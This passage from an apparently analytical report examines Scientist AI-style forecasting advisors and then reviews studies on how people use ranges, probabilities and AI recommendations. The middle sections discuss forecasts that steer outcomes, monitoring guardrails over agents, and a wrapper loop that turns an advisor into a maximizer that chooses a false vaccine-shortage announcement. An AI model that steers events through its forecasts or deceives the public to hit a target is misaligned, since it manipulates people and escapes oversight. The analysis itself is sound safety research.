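Critics also doubt that such a predictor would be accurate, partly because a system that never acts may be unable to learn what causes what. If nobody had recorded staffing in the example of the 100 counties, no number of such records could show whether mobile clinics really do better than reminders (60% against 40%) or only look better because well-staffed counties chose them (with true rates of 45% and 55%). A predictor that assigned these explanations equal probability would forecast 52.5% for clinics and 47.5% for reminders. This forecast would honestly reflect that uncertainty,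 but it would favor the worse plan if the second explanation were right.

This objection is correct about data that comes only from observation. But a training set can also include experiments that other people ran, and some causal knowledge is easy to get. For example, causes come before their effects, a rule that Bengio and colleagues build into their causal models, and people are usually right when they say that one thing caused another. Vivalt's results are also encouraging, since her language models forecast the results of randomized studies reasonably well without running any. The objection is strongest for plans that resemble no past experiment. For those, the advisor can suggest a trial, but somebody else has to run it.

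Another criticism is that a predictor will be less accurate if it ignores its own influence. If school clinics have a 60% chance of reaching their target without a published forecast, but publishing that figure prompts enough parents to act that the chance rises to 65%, a predictor that ignores this effect and forecasts 60% will be five points too low.

Scientist AI is supposed to avoid this by treating the release of a forecast as an event with effects of its own. The software looks for a number q that remains correct after its release:

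q = P(Y | do(release q))

Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success if the published forecast is 80%, and each point by which the forecast falls short of 80% adds a quarter of a point to that chance. A published forecast of 64% would then be accurate, because it falls 16 points short and so raises the chance by 4 points, to 64%.

Some questions have several such numbers, like the three self-fulfilling forecasts in the bank example. Bengio and colleagues let the surrounding software, rather than the predictor, choose among them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the least harmful. That rule is sensible for a bank, but it means the system as a whole chooses which future to bring about.

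### Past results and live results

Turtel and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning, but they graded forecasts only on past events. Their training is still consequence-invariant in the ordinary sense of the rule, because a forecast can't earn a better score by changing events that have already happened.

| | Events that are already over | Live results, used immediately | Live results, saved for a later training run |
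|---|---|---|---|
| Can a forecast change the result that grades it? | No | Yes | No, but an earlier version's forecast may have |
| Does training reward steering? | No | Yes | Not directly |
| How quickly does the advisor learn of new conditions? | Slowly | Quickly | After each new run |

Bengio and colleagues permit the first and third methods. Under the third, if last year's advisor persuaded a county to run posters and the posters failed, that failure can be included in next year's training data like any other record. Next year's advisor then learns from data that last year's advisor influenced, but it is not rewarded for that influence.

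It is less clear whether training on past events meets the mathematical definition, because Bengio and colleagues haven't fully worked out how the definition relates to the plain rule. Turtel and colleagues also started with GPT-OSS-120B, a model that had already learned to imitate people and follow instructions. Later training on past events adds no reward for steering, but it may not remove goals the model picked up earlier. This is one reason Scientist AI isn't supposed to start from an existing language model. Training a new model from scratch is enormously expensive, so a company that wanted to sell an advisor soon would probably retrain an existing one and accept a weaker safety argument.

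Sealed forecasts, which nobody reads until the outcome is known, could give developers recent results without rewarding the advisor for influencing events. If 200 counties use the advisor, it could also make sealed forecasts for 40 others until the flu season is over. Those forecasts can't change what happens, so developers could safely use them to grade the advisor or choose between versions. The 40 counties would have to choose their plans without the advisor's help and without hearing about the forecasts from their neighbors. A model that could tell sealed questions from open ones might still use its answers to the open ones to influence outcomes.

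### Whether people would choose a forecaster over an agent

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that tools will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents are better at getting things done, because they don't wait for a person to read, decide and act. They are also better at learning, because they can choose which data to look at, run experiments, use other software and decide how long to think. Companies that insist on tools would therefore fall behind.

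Yudkowsky had made a similar point about older software. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without human approval. Trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People stay involved mainly where their advice is worth more than the delay it causes.

By 2026 the industry had mostly developed as Branwen expected. As Bengio describes, developers now train the leading models to complete tasks by using software tools and dealing with people. Chatbots that answer questions and leave the user to act are still common, but the same companies are turning them into agents.

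The evidence on learning is more mixed. The best AI forecasters search for their own information, which supports Branwen's argument. But most of the improvement in Ye and colleagues' AlphaBet came from using articles better, not from finding better ones, so a forecaster limited to a fixed set of documents might lose little accuracy. Searching an archive also isn't the kind of agency that worries people most. Bengio and colleagues would allow a predictor's software to look things up solely to make its answers more accurate, provided the lookups never train the predictor to influence the world.

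The value of an agent's speed depends on the decision. The officer chooses one campaign a year, needs her board's approval, and will have to explain the campaign if it fails, so saving a few hours is worth almost nothing to her. But a system that only forecasts is useless to a trading firm unless something else acts on the forecast at once. So the premise looks reasonable for slow, expensive decisions that somebody has to answer for, and false for much of the economy.

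According to Be Giant, LawZero plans for Scientist AI's first job to be watching other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. A predictor that makes agents safer doesn't have to compete with them, which largely answers Branwen's point about competition. But the safety bound doesn't cover this use, because the predictor and the AI system it watches together form an agent.

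Blocking actions is also harder than withholding answers, because the guardrail assumes that doing nothing is safe. If an agent already runs the county's clinics, blocking its next vaccine order could leave hundreds of people without vaccine. Bengio and colleagues note that a guardrail for agents needs a cautious default action for such cases.

### Turning an advisor into an agent

Someone could also make an agent out of an advisor without touching the advisor. In his 2011 exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn suggested adding a main loop that uses the predictor to maximize some quantity. For the county, a contractor could write a short program that does the following every Monday:

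1. Ask a language model to draft 500 plans for the week.
2. Ask the advisor to forecast the vaccinations from each plan.
3. Book and pay for the plan with the highest p50.
4. Add the week's results to the next request.

The advisor still only answers questions and may have no preferences at all, but the program as a whole has the goal of maximizing vaccinations and the means to pursue it. If one of the 500 drafts is the false announcement that the vaccine is running out, the program will choose it for its high forecast. An honest advisor makes this worse in one respect, because the program can rely on its forecasts to find plans that work.

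Karnofsky thought Tallinn was probably right, but he replied that a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded person. That doubt was fair in 2011 but is weaker now that developers train models to operate software and deal with people, because the contractor can connect the loop to an existing agent.

No training method can prevent this, so the remaining safeguards are outside the model. A vendor could refuse to forecast more than 20 plans per request, which would hardly affect the officer but would slow down a program that needs thousands of forecasts. A contractor could get around the limit by opening more accounts. It would be more dependable for the county to require a named employee to approve each payment, but this works only if the employee reads the forecasts. If she approves whatever is at the top of the list every Monday, the same payments go out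 as under the contractor's program.

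## How people decide when shown ranges and probabilities

An employee who reads every forecast may still misunderstand the numbers, or understand them and choose badly. A range with probabilities takes more effort to read than a single best estimate, so an advisor should give the range only if it leads to better choices.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from LeClerc (2014), *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, in which students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 winter days, they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. LeClerc and the psychologist Susan Joslyn had published research on such decisions in 2012.

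Every student saw a forecast of the night's low temperature, such as 35°F. One group also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, such as 20%, and another saw it as a frequency, such as 20 out of 100 "days like this". Salting is worth its cost when the chance of freezing times $6,000 is more than $1,000, so when the chance is above about 17%.

LeClerc graded each choice by its expected cost. By that measure, a manager who skips the salt when there is a 40% chance of freezing has made a bad choice, even if the night turns out warm. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, for judging decisions by what people could have known at the time.

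In the table, the last two columns cover days when the chance of freezing was a little below or a little above 17%.

| Forecast | Average extra cost per day, compared with the best choices | Salted when it wasn't worth it | Didn't salt when it was worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |

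Adding either kind of probability reduced the extra cost by 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect. The difference between percentages and frequencies was not statistically significant.

LeClerc also varied the accuracy of the forecasts. On half of the days, the actual temperatures were spread twice as widely around the same forecasts, which raised the average chance of freezing from 25% to 36%. On days when salting was the right choice under both conditions, students who saw probabilities salted 72% of the time when the risk was higher, up from 64%. Those who saw no probabilities, including a group that got advice on whether to salt, salted 58% of the time, down from 63%. They could not see that the risk had grown, because neither the best estimate nor the advice had changed. The officer would have the same problem if shown only the p50s of two clinic plans, both 2,400 extra vaccinations,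 when one plan has a p10 of 500 and the other a p10 of 2,000.

Students who saw probabilities still made some mistakes. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, those who saw a percentage left the roads unsalted more often than those who saw only the temperature. At a 20% chance, skipping the salt raises the expected cost only from $1,000 to $1,200, so the percentage group could make this error often and still do better overall. But the error suggests that people dismiss small probabilities even when acting on them would save money on average. Of the 155 students who saw percentages or frequencies and described their strategy, only two mentioned weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Among those who said they used a percentage as their cutoff, the average was about 31%, almost twice the correct cutoff of about 17%. A county with the same habit would not buy a $2,000 credit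 line against a 25% chance of a $10,000 penalty, even though the expected penalty is $2,500.

The benefit also depended on the order of the trials. The table's results come from about 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Among the 134 who began with the less accurate ones, the format did not significantly affect the quality of their decisions. Bad early experiences with an advisor might therefore remove much of the benefit of seeing its probabilities.

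### Numbers, words and pictures

A picture can show a whole distribution rather than the single point a sentence usually gives. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) compared ten displays in a game about catching a bus. Each of the 408 players, recruited online, used one display to make about 40 decisions about when to go to the bus stop. They earned coins for time spent at places such as a festival or a museum, and lost coins for time spent waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for a later one. The coins became real money at the end.

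The best display was a quantile dot plot with 50 dots above a timeline. Each dot stands for a 2% chance that the bus will arrive at about the time below it, so three dots to the left of the eight-minute mark mean a 6% chance of missing the bus by arriving then. By the last decision, players with this display averaged 97% of the best possible expected payoff, five percentage points more than players who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval: two to eight points).

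Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, 4 points lower than without information about uncertainty. The worst decisions can improve a lot even when the average improves only a little. Fernandes and colleagues predicted from their results that over 95% of final decisions with the 50-dot display would earn at least 80% of the best payoff, while some decisions without it would earn less than 70%.

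Some players read a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The 60% and 99% versions worked nearly as well as a plot with 20 dots, but the 85% version was hardly better than giving no probability. Fernandes and colleagues think the trouble is that the most useful probability depends on the stakes. Someone going to an important meeting may want a 99% chance of catching the bus, while someone meeting friends for lunch might accept 85%. With a dot plot, both can count dots to find the time that gives them the chance they want.

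A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did almost as well as the 50 dots, even though earlier researchers had worried that the public would find such curves confusing. Bars that marked the middle 50% and 95% of arrival times did worse, as did a smooth hill-shaped curve. The officer's table may have the same weakness, because a p10, a p50 and a p90 give her about as much information as those bars. She can't easily work out the chance of at least 2,000 extra vaccinations from those three numbers.

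Giving probabilities only in words is riskier still. Fernandes and colleagues note from earlier research that people differ in how they read a phrase such as "very likely", and that the same person may read it differently in another context. If the advisor called an overrun "unlikely", one board member might think of 5% and another of 25%. With a 20% limit on the chance of an overrun, the first would approve the clinics and the second would reject them, and they might not notice that they had read the forecast differently.

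### Misreading the ends and the middle of a range

People can also misunderstand what a range describes. Fernandes and colleagues mention readers who see a range for tomorrow's high temperature and think its lower end is tomorrow's low. Someone who misread the clinics' range of 500 to 4,000 in a similar way might think 500 was the forecast for a bad flu season.

Another mistake is to treat the ends of a range as the lowest and highest possible results. Hullman and colleagues describe a person who assumes that every answer on a list is equally likely and that no other answer is possible. If the officer treated a p10 and a p90 this way, she would ignore a 20% chance of a result outside the range, including a 10% chance of one on the side that could embarrass her in front of the county board.

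The evidence is more reassuring about the opposite habit, reading the middle value as the forecast and ignoring the rest. In pilot tests, Fernandes and colleagues found that players did about equally well whether or not the display also gave the most likely arrival time. Many of LeClerc's students seem to have allowed for error without prompting. Among those who used a temperature as their cutoff, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing. People apparently know that a best estimate can be wrong, but they can't tell from the number alone how wrong it is likely to be.

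### Choosing from a set of possible answers

For questions with a fixed list of answers, an advisor can give a conformal set, a list of possible answers that is longer when the model is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of such sets with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a Wikipedia sentence. Some got no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often.

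On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people given no help, by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people given lists of three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7. The sets did not consistently make people faster. They helped most when they contained only one answer, which showed people that the model was confident.

No group saw only the model's top answer, so the trial can't show whether a conformal set is better than a single best estimate. On two of the three tasks, people shown conformal sets would have done better by always accepting the model's top answer. For the Reddit comments, they were right 59% of the time, while the model's top answer was right 67% of the time.

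The trial offers some evidence that people, as a group, do not treat conformal sets as infallible. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, which was between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the task. Participants chose an answer from the set at nearly the same rate, within about one percentage point. However, they may not have gone outside the sets in the cases where the right answer was missing.

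People may do better if they have to choose from the model's set of suggested answers. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a study in which 2,751 people sorted images into 16 categories. Those who had to pick from the set were more accurate than those who could also pick something else, and this held for every competitive setting of the sets' size. People working alone were right 76% of the time and the model alone 85%, so the restriction made people rely more on a model that was more accurate than they were.

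The same restriction can harm someone who would have chosen correctly alone, if the set leaves out the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez developed a way to keep the frequency of such harm below a limit the user chooses, and found a trade-off between limiting harm and raising average accuracy. A county that let its officer choose only from the advisor's shortlist would face this trade-off without knowing whether the advisor's judgment was better than the officer's. Researchers can check answers in image sorting, but the best flu campaign depends partly on what the county wants.

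Hullman and colleagues also point out that a set doesn't give the probability of each answer in it, so there is no single best way to use one to make a decision. Other researchers have proved that the best policy for a very cautious person is to pick the action with the least bad worst case within the set. Suppose the officer saw only the ranges of 600 to 1,400 extra vaccinations for reminders and 500 to 4,000 for clinics. She would choose reminders if she compared the lower ends, but clinics if she compared the midpoints. She needs the probabilities within the ranges to know how much she would be giving up either way.

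### When the forecast comes in sentences

A language model's internal confidence may be a reasonable guide to its accuracy, but its answers may not convey that confidence to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap with 301 people. Participants read a model's answer and explanation for a question, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible next words.

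With ordinary explanations, people could hardly tell the models' right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. People's estimates were also worse calibrated than the models' confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

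Steyvers and colleagues then had the models rewrite their explanations at three levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and three lengths. People believed an answer less when it began by expressing doubt, as they should. They also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations typically had 115 words, its short ones 34, and its shortest, which gave only the answer and the level of confidence, about 9.

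Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers calculated this from answers they had already collected, by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to match. The matched wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so recognizing a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. The officer is in a stronger position, because she can choose reminders if she learns that the forecast for clinics is very uncertain.

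The models in that study, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models' answers may convey uncertainty more accurately, but readers would still be impressed by length. An advisor that wrote three paragraphs about the clinics and one line about the reminders could bias the officer's choice even if every number were right.

A language model can also help people organize evidence without forecasting anything. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 54 people, in which participants chose between two options after uncovering facts about them one at a time. An assistant summarized participants' notes, either as a brief overview or with the details preserved. People chose more accurately and felt more confident with the assistant, especially when the useful facts came in no predictable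 order. The assistant gave no probabilities, so the results support giving people a good summary of the facts behind a forecast, but they don't show whether the forecast itself helps.

### A better display for the health officer

The road and bus games are the most relevant of these experiments because they tested decisions with costs and uncertain results, but they differ from the officer's choice in important ways. Players knew what every mistake would cost, whereas the officer has to decide how many extra vaccinations would justify spending another $130,000. Players could also learn from results they saw within seconds, while she sees one result a year. The games' probabilities were accurate because the researchers generated the results from them. LeClerc's students trusted forecasts more when they included probabilities, which would be a problem if the probabilities were wrong.

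Most importantly, players looked at one uncertain quantity at a time, while the officer has to compare several plans, each with an uncertain cost and result. The experiments support giving her probabilities and letting her read off the chance of whatever target matters to her, but they don't show how well she would weigh those chances against the budget.

With that caution, a dot display could replace the three quantiles. Here each dot stands for a 1-in-20 chance, and the ranges between the quantiles are based on the assumption that the forecasts are roughly bell-shaped.

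| Extra vaccinations | Text reminders | Mobile clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | ● | ●● |
| 500–999 | ●●●●●●●●● | ● |
| 1,000–1,999 | ●●●●●●●●●● | ●●●●● |
| 2,000–2,999 | | ●●●●●● |
| 3,000–3,999 | | ●●●● |
| 4,000 or more | | ●● |

If the board wants at least 2,000 extra vaccinations, the officer can count 12 dots out of 20 for the clinics, a 60% chance, and none for the reminders. If 500 would be enough, the reminders have 19 dots and the clinics 18. The top and bottom rows also make it harder to mistake the p10 and p90 for the lowest and highest possible results.

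The display should show costs the same way. Three dots out of 20 would represent the clinics' 15% chance of an overrun, but LeClerc's results suggest that the user might dismiss a risk of that size. The display should therefore put the consequence next to the dots: an average overrun of $30,000 if the county keeps paying, or clinics that close early if it stops at $200,000. It should also state which of these the vaccination forecast assumes. If she decides before seeing the forecasts how large a chance of an overrun she would accept, she would find it harder to dismiss the risk afterward.

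She may also want to know the chance that clinics would do better than reminders. Both results depend on the same flu season, so the advisor should forecast the difference between the plans directly. Treating the results as independent would put the chance at a little over 80%. Any written explanations of the plans should be about equally long and detailed.

Researchers could test such a display on the kind of choice it is meant for. They could ask health officers from many counties to state their goals and limits, show them the same hypothetical plans in different formats, and check how often each officer's choice fits her stated goals. The test wouldn't need a single right answer for everyone, and researchers wouldn't have to wait for a flu season to end.

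## Over-reliance on AI recommendations

A clear display helps the officer understand a forecast, but she still has to notice when the forecast is wrong. Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to adopt a machine's answer without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes earlier research from aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip the check when they have many other things to think about.

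The officer could over-rely on the advisor in two ways. She might believe that the mobile clinics will add about 2,400 vaccinations when the evidence supports only 1,200. Or she might get accurate forecasts but choose the clinics just because they have the highest p50, without asking what the county needs. Most experiments study only the first kind of mistake, because they use questions with a known right answer.

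Suppose an AI system advises a user on 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If the user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, her over-reliance rate is 75%. If she also rejects 8 of the 80 right answers, her under-reliance rate is 10%.

These rates can exaggerate the effect of the advice, because people sometimes make the same mistakes without it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. On questions the AI got wrong, trained tutors who saw its answer gave the same wrong answer 66% of the time. Tutors who saw no advice gave that answer 52% of the time, so the advice probably accounts for only about 14 of the 66 percentage points.

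Researchers can separate the two by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe two measures that use both answers. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when she starts out wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she starts out right and the advice is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

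### Changes in judgment that accuracy hides

Advice can change how people judge evidence without changing how often they are right. Suppose a state reviewer reads 200 county plans, half of which would reach their targets, and approves the ones she expects to succeed. She does this once alone and once with an AI system's recommendations.

| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Correct decisions |
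|---|---|---|---|
| Without recommendations | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 134 of 200 |
| With recommendations | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 134 of 200 |

Her accuracy is 67% with or without recommendations, but with them she approves three times as many plans that will fail. If each failure wastes $170,000, the 34 additional failures cost the state $5.8 million. She also approves 34 more good plans, so whether the change is harmful depends on how much a good plan is worth.

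Signal detection theory describes such changes with two numbers. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone tells good plans from bad ones, and the threshold (c) is how much evidence she needs before saying yes. With H for the share of good plans she approves and F for the share of bad ones,

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. The reviewer's sensitivity is therefore about 1 in both rows of the table, while her threshold falls from about 0.5 to −0.5. She is no better at telling good plans from bad ones, but she needs less evidence to approve a plan.

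### Giving evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed decision support that makes no recommendations. He compares two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you which decision is right and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

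Miller calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI. In his example, a system for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. The doctor picks one to explore, and the system shows which features of the lesion support it and which count against it. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore. The officer's yearly choice of a flu campaign fits that description.

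In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) tested the idea on 290 people in the UK. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. In each puzzle, they saw 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and judged whether a given theme was present. The advice came from answers GPT-4 had produced beforehand, which the researchers selected so that 70% were right. One group had no help, and each of the other four had a different kind.

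| Kind of help | Threshold, compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, measured by the Brier score, or in sensitivity. But all three groups that got recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present. This threshold fell the most in the group whose recommendations came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. In the groups that got a recommendation alone or with an explanation, the threshold also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. It stayed about the same for people who had no help and for people who only explored evidence.

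People who explored the evidence without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who got only a recommendation.

The lower threshold that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't always worse. Their statistical model started with a very cautious threshold of 1.16. For someone with a sensitivity of 1, lowering it by 0.34 would raise the share of real themes she accepts from 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from 5% to 9%. That is a good trade in a word puzzle, but it would be a terrible one for a forensic analyst matching suspects to evidence, the case that inspired the experiment, because the analyst would accuse nearly twice as many innocent people.

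The advantage of exploring evidence is also less certain than it looks in the table. The recommendation-only and evidence-only thresholds differ by 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When withholding the recommendation helps

An earlier experiment, reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), found a clearer benefit. Its 302 participants estimated whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction. A third saw only the evidence behind the prediction, not the prediction itself.

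| Participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |

People who saw evidence for all three prices made the best estimates, as measured by Brier score, and took about as long as the others. They also ignored more good advice than people who saw the prediction. This did little harm, partly because the researchers chose questions so that the model was wrong half the time, which gave people many chances to benefit from doubting it.

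A more accurate model would change the result. If the percentages in the table stayed the same and the model were right 90% of the time, people who saw the prediction would accept a wrong answer or reject a right one on about 23 of every 100 houses, compared with about 27 for people who saw evidence for all three prices. The two error rates would be equal if the model were right about 76% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because people would probably trust a better model more, but it suggests that withholding recommendations is most useful when the system is often wrong.

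Evidence alone can also mislead people. For one house, the evidence strongly favored a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no significant improvement. Participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, and could earn up to £6 for accuracy. One group had no help, one saw the model's estimate, one saw evidence for and against, and one saw both. In the evaluative AI condition, participants could click a button to see the evidence. Participants made little use of the evidence. Miller had acknowledged this risk, since people who ignore a machine's explanations may ignore its evidence too. Le and colleagues showed some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's evaluative AI group had to request it, which may explain part of the difference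 in results.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, keeps the recommendation but makes people think before they get it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three cognitive forcing designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Depending on the design, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

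| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | — |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered almost half of the accuracy they had lost to bad advice. But it did not significantly improve their accuracy across all the meals, and people with no AI were still the most accurate when the AI was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

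People gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Those who said they trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. The benefits of the designs were larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. A vendor that chose its design from customer satisfaction surveys would probably drop the features that help users catch the most errors.

For the officer, cognitive forcing could mean writing down her own p10, p50 and p90 for each plan before opening the advisor's table. If she expects 1,000 extra vaccinations from the clinics and the advisor forecasts 2,400, she has a reason to check whether its forecast uses information she lacks. The extra hour would be a small burden, but she might become attached to her own numbers. Le and colleagues cite research in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice were less likely to use it, even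 though the AI was more accurate than they were.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone by 0.23. In decision tasks, this shortfall was 0.27.

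The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

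Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so individual entries may contain errors. But the pattern matches the earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different studies.

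This is often a good argument for letting the AI decide when a task has a right answer, such as spotting fake reviews. The officer's choice of plan depends on what the county wants, so there is no right answer to score the AI against. But her forecasts do have right answers. If the advisor predicts better than she does, adjusting its forecast toward her own guess will usually make it worse, so she should change it only when she has relevant information that it lacks.

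In the 2026 analysis, experiments that divided a task between people and AI, as an advisor does, had better results, including when compared with the better of the two working alone. The researchers warn that this may reflect other features of the experiments. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not significant. Dividing tasks this way is promising, but few researchers have tested it directly.

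### Experts

Experts might resist bad advice better than the online volunteers in most experiments, but evidence on experts is limited. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 47 tutors were more likely than 48 people without tutoring training to reject an AI's bad advice, but they were also more likely to reject its good advice. The AI was right 80% of the time. When participants saw only its answer, tutors accepted 66% of its wrong answers and rejected 21% of its right ones, while the untrained group accepted 76% and rejected 13%. Because most of the advice was right, the untrained group was slightly more accurate over the whole experiment, at 74.7% against 71.2%. However, the tutors were not highly expert. Their average age was 22, and without AI they judged praise no better than the untrained group.

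Adding a written explanation made tutors reject fewer of the AI's right answers (16%) but accept more of its wrong ones (75%). They spent about ten seconds on each question instead of six, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Doctors benefited much more in a study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The 46 dermatology doctors first answered medical questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance were both about 64%, so on average the doctors neither over-trusted nor under-trusted the model.

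The averages hide a large effect of the sources.

| | Doctor thought a source supported the AI | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

Checking the sources was sensible because the AI was right more often when they supported its answer. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. These numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused all of the difference, because a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. An advisor that lists past campaigns beside its forecasts would probably create the same risk. Users could take a report from a well-staffed city as strong support for running clinics in a county short of nurses.

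Other medical studies have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes three randomized trials. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis whether doctors saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either of the later trials. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding pictures that explained the advice did not solve the problem.

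*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-supported estimates by pathologists of whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of a sample. The pathologists switched sides to agree with the AI only 67 times, but 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make right-to-wrong switches more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

### Influence without a recommendation

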